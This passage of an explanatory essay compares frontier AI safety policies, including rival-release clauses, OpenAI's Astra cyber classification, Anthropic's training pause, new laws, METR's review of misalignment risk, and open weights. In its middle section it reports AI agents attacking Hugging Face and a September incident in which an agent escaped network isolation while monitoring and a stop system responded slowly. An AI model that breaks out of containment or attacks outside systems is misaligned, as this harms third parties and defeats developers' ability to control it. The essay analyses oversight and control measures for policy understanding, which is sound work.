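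| Needed before release | Adequate safeguards, once a model reaches a danger threshold | A written assessment of the risks | A safety case, once a model reaches a danger threshold |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee | The chief executive and a senior officer responsible for the policy | An internal governance body |
| Internal use | Covered for the most dangerous abilities | Covered | Covered for large-scale use of some models |
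| If a rival goes first | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on conditions | Anthropic no longer promises to stop alone | Google may make its own precautions depend on other companies' |

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches "High" if it gives someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The "Critical" threshold is for dangers with no real precedent. For models that reach it, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release them.

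OpenAI gives little weight to "learning from use" for these dangers. It tracks an ability only if the resulting harm would be immediate or irreparable, so correcting the mistake after the first case wouldn't work. It also acknowledges that new kinds of severe harm may call for strong safeguards before anyone has suffered them.

OpenAI's framework covers very little of what can go wrong. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users fell far below that level. The framework also tracks only abilities that OpenAI can measure, so it can't set a threshold for a failure that nobody has thought of.

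Astra was the first real test of the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company decided on 7 August that the model might have reached that threshold for cyberattacks. The framework had no safeguard standard for this level and required OpenAI to halt further development until it had written one. OpenAI paused many of Astra's training and evaluation jobs but continued some that met its new security requirements. It hadn't yet confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, so it could argue that the rule didn't require a complete halt.

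On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the classification and described the safeguards the company now required. OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after its first finding. The rule made the company slow down and spend money on security. However, OpenAI employees wrote the missing standard and judged that Astra met it, and their company would profit from the release.

### When a rival releases first

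A clause in OpenAI's framework allows the company to change how much protection it requires after a rival's release. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported the clause when it first appeared. A rival's release doesn't affect whether OpenAI classes a model's help with weapons as High, because the company compares that help with the tools available in 2021.

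OpenAI may use the clause to lower its safeguards only if it has rigorously confirmed that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, admit the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

These conditions are sensible for one company, since a second model with the same dangerous ability may add little harm. The clause would work less well if every company had one. Suppose the first careless release creates a 2% yearly risk of a catastrophe, and five other companies then relax their safeguards, each adding 0.2 percentage points. Each could call its own addition minor and truthfully say that it was more careful than the worst company in the industry, but together they would raise the risk to 3%.

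Google's version is vaguer. The company says some precautions are much less effective unless the whole industry takes them, and that its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Earlier versions of its policy had committed it to pausing if it couldn't meet its own safeguard standards, with an exception if a rival was already creating the same danger. Version 3 separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Although the company was founded to be careful, it gave the "competition" reason for this change: if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

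All three companies therefore accept competition as a reason to take fewer precautions than they would otherwise think right. Financial regulators don't accept that reason, and an American broker must keep the limits on its orders even if another broker has none.

### A stop button and what it depends on

OpenAI tightened its rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published that September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complications that aviation and nuclear power don't have.

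OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff and release to outsiders. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes the arrangements in detail.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation, because it doesn't think it can yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. It cuts frontier training off from the internet and has teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out. These attempts test a barrier much better than confirming that it exists. Knight Capital, for example, had a limit on its trading account that couldn't stop anything, and Citigroup switched off an important control without noticing.

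OpenAI also built a central system, Control Room, that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the machines that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function. For frontier research, output also stops if Control Room fails. Most of the 35-second delay occurs because the machines briefly store their permission to run, and OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

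The September escape shows why the speed of the button may not matter much. Monitoring software detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the job. Saving a few seconds would have made no difference. The month before, OpenAI had said that when its monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If this alert was of that kind, they were about two hours late.

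The system now stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet. This is much closer to the controls that trading firms use, because it doesn't rely on someone deciding to interrupt expensive work. It still depends on detection, which takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

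The strongest barrier disappears when staff start using a model for real work, and the model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and other systems. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, and relies instead on the model's training, software that blocks dangerous actions, and monitoring. Before the change, it tests the model for attempts to get around restrictions and replays past coding work by employees. A broker's order limits stay in place while the program trades, whereas OpenAI has to loosen its most easily tested limit when the model becomes useful.

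Releasing a model outside the company exposes it to people who want to use it to do harm. For these releases, OpenAI runs more tests, publishes the results and, for its most capable models, has outside organisations test them too. After release, it looks for patterns of abuse across several accounts, which a filter that checks one conversation would miss.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Westover objects to the whole approach. He argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Companies and auditors would rely on unprincipled judgements while under great pressure to continue, and a dangerous model might then be released with their approval. He also thinks a rule that blocks only dangerous deployments would act too late.

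The September escape supports part of his criticism, because OpenAI's safety case had rested on a false assumption. But writing the assumption down helped staff see which part of the argument had failed. Safety cases seem useful for finding weak points, but much less reliable as a basis for deciding to go ahead.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced several restrictions that the company's policy did not clearly require. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

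*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the reasons for the pause. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security for their weights. No incident had prompted the pause. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay may do very little to postpone dangerous AI, however. The AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, estimated that it would push dangerous capabilities back by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the estimate assumes research and development continue during the delay. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

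A six-week delay to a model can set research back by only a few days. Suppose the next model would make Anthropic's researchers 6% faster. If it arrives 42 days late, they lose 6% of 42 days' work, or about two and a half days. Meanwhile, they keep making discoveries that they can use in the delayed run. The group's model differs in detail, but its result also depends on research continuing during the delay. If Anthropic had stopped its research too, the effective delay would have been much longer.

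The delay can still be useful despite the small estimate, because Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights. Security staff get six more weeks to work on that, whatever happens to capabilities elsewhere. A better test of the policy would be whether the weights are harder to steal in January.

Waiting before using a finished model for further AI research has a larger effect. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, and Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay accumulates because each new model has to wait, but it is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's estimates are similar, but they aren't independent confirmation because both sets of estimates used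 the AI Futures Project's modelling.

The disagreement is partly about how long it will take to learn to build such systems safely. Amodei thinks companies can make the risks very small with the right choices, and that stopping development is neither possible nor desirable. Lifland and his colleagues think very low risk would take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China. Six weeks is far too short if they are right, but a few well-used months could matter a great deal if Amodei is.

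Amodei's decision weakens the claim that competition leaves a company no choice, since Anthropic accepted a delay that it considered costly while its rivals kept working. To help such decisions spread, Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this tactic but points out that Anthropic's presence at the frontier also makes everyone race faster.

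EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to publish a policy on the pace of development by mid-January. Until then, the company's leaders could reverse the November restrictions as freely as they imposed them.

### What the law requires

Governments have made some of these promises enforceable, but mostly by requiring companies to write down and disclose what they do.

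| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main demand before release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Law in force; signing the Code is voluntary | Assess severe risks, judge them acceptable and report to the EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a summary of the risk assessment | $1 million per violation |
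| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; due to take effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitments, signed in September 2026 | Hire an outside auditor by 31 December | None |

The EU comes closest to requiring evidence that a model is safe. A company that signs the Code of Practice promises to put a model on the market only if it has judged the severe risks acceptable, and it must usually let independent evaluators assess the model. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's duties. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine companies a year later. It can also tell a company to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers are too new to have a record like that of the American and British financial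 regulators.

According to TensorFeed, California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places the heaviest duties on developers that earn over $500 million a year. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, but the law doesn't require a company to show that its model is safe. They must also report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

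California can therefore enforce more against a company with a demanding framework than against one with a vague framework. OpenAI now has two frameworks. In May it introduced the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026), while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also notes that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. California could probably penalise OpenAI for breaking the Frontier Governance Framework, but not for every broken promise in the Preparedness Framework.

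The maximum fine, $1 million, is also small. It is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, and the leading companies earn many times more. Publicity, or a lawsuit from someone the model has harmed, may deter companies more.

A threshold based on computing power will also become outdated. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and could fall outside the law. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework avoids this by setting thresholds for what a model can do, but these only work if its abilities are measured correctly.

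New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version agreed with the governor instead relies on disclosure and reporting, much as California's law does. Companies will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents.

The White House accord covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have standards to check against. That gap is manageable if they spend the month learning how each company works, but an audit done without the standards would be a poor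 basis for approving a release.

None of the American rules here lets an official block a release because a model is too dangerous. Amodei wants the government to have that power over both releases and internal use. Lifland agrees. He expects disputed decisions, but he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even when they have followed every rule. That would make it harder for a company to use compliance to pass responsibility to the regulator.

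### Low risk, mostly because of limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the most detailed public attempt to argue that a company's frontier models are safe enough to use. On misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment of a kind it hasn't found is very unlikely. It adds that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent some of the disasters that could still occur.

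METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published a review of this argument in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

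This matters because the argument relies partly on models' limited ability, and that is the part companies are working hardest to change. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model could carry out a catastrophic plan, a 5% chance that it would try, and a 40% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. If these are independent, the risk is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.40, or 0.1%. If the next model certainly has the ability and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 2%. Nobody knows the real figures, but people could not foresee such an increase from a good record with weaker models.

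OpenAI had relied on the same kind of evidence, writing in April 2025 that its models' limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to release in the areas it tracked. Less than 17 months later, it classed Astra as Critical for cyberattacks.

Access to unpublished material also affected METR's review. Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version of its report, and those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

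METR can't fine Anthropic or require it to change anything. After Citigroup's $444 billion order, British regulators could use years of warnings and internal audits when deciding on a penalty. Outside evaluators of AI companies mostly work by agreement with the company, which could choose a more sympathetic group next time.

Both leading companies have started to give evaluators more access. In September, Anthropic committed to having outsiders work inside the company with access similar to its employees'. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The pilot includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The White House accord called for similar steps between the two announcements, so OpenAI may have been following the government as much as its rival. The arrangement will be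 most useful if, before a release, evaluators can publish conclusions the company dislikes.

### Models that nobody can recall

Almost all the safeguards in these policies depend on the model staying on machines the developer or its partners control. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. It can't watch how people use their copies, block an abusive customer or install a better filter. The European Commission can tell it to withdraw the model, but that won't delete the copies already on other people's computers.

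Suppose a million people download a model, and its developer then finds a dangerous fault and publishes a corrected version. If 90% of them switch, 100,000 faulty copies remain, and anyone who wants to exploit the fault has good reason to keep one. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests offers limited protection, because a skilled user can remove the refusals with further training. The expectation that damage will be limited is therefore a weak reason for publishing the weights of a model that could do severe harm.

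Safeguards lowered under a rival-release clause are also harder to restore if the competitor has published its model's weights. A company responding to a competitor's unguarded service can raise its safeguards again when that service closes, but once weights are published, the danger that justified the lower safeguards may never go away.

Developers still have good reasons to publish weights. Hospitals and banks can run a model on their own machines without sending private records to another company. Researchers can examine its internal workings and repeat experiments on a version that won't change. Small firms can adapt it cheaply, and customers don't have to worry that the developer will raise prices or shut the model down. Wide access also keeps a few companies from deciding alone who may use a powerful technology. Defenders, like attackers, can study an open model's weaknesses.

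These benefits are large for models that can't do much harm, which is most models. In a 2024 report, an agency of the US Department of Commerce found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights in general, and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead. That conclusion was reasonable for the models of the time, but models have become much more capable since, so it is little help in deciding whether to publish a model at Astra's level.

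Since the developer can't correct a mistake after publication, it should test the most dangerous version someone could make from the model, not just the version it plans to publish. OpenAI did this before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cyberattacks. It still fell short of OpenAI's High threshold, and in biology it was only slightly more capable than models people could already download.

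That is far better evidence than showing that the original model refuses dangerous requests. It can still become outdated, because outsiders may later find better training methods or connect the model to more powerful tools. A developer can allow for this by publishing only models that fall well below the threshold, or by offering a model as a hosted service first and publishing its weights months later. In those months the developer could learn from how people use the model while still able to switch it off, but it wouldn't learn what people could do by retraining the weights.
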